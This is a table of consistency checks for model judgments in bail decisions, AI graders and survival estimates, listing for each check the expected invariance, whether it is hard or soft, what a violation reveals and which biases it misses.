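| Law: reworded fact | Same verdict | Hard if the meaning is the same | Verdicts that depend on phrasing | Bias that doesn't depend on phrasing |
| Law: worse criminal record | No better chance of bail | Nearly hard for an added conviction, softer for a changed charge | Suspects who benefit from a worse record | Too much or too little weight on the record |
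| Graders: answers in reverse order | Same preference | Hard | Bias towards one position | A wrong preference in both orders |
| Graders: three or more answers | Preferences form a ranking | Hard without ties, soft with them | Preferences that go in a circle | A consistent ranking in the wrong order |
| Graders: whole list and single rules | Same overall verdict | Hard only if the rules don't modify each other | Rules that the grader overlooks in a long list | Rules that it misreads every time |
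| Survival: five and ten years | Ten-year chance is no higher | Hard | Survival that rises with time | Too much optimism about both dates |
| Survival: alive or dead | Add up to 1 | Hard | Conflicting estimates of one risk | Survival too high and death too low by the same amount |
| Survival: group and subgroups | Weighted average | Hard if the group is fixed | Group figures that don't match their parts | The same error in every subgroup |
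| Survival: added illness | Usually lower survival | Soft | Illnesses that appear to protect patients | An effect in the right direction but of the wrong size |
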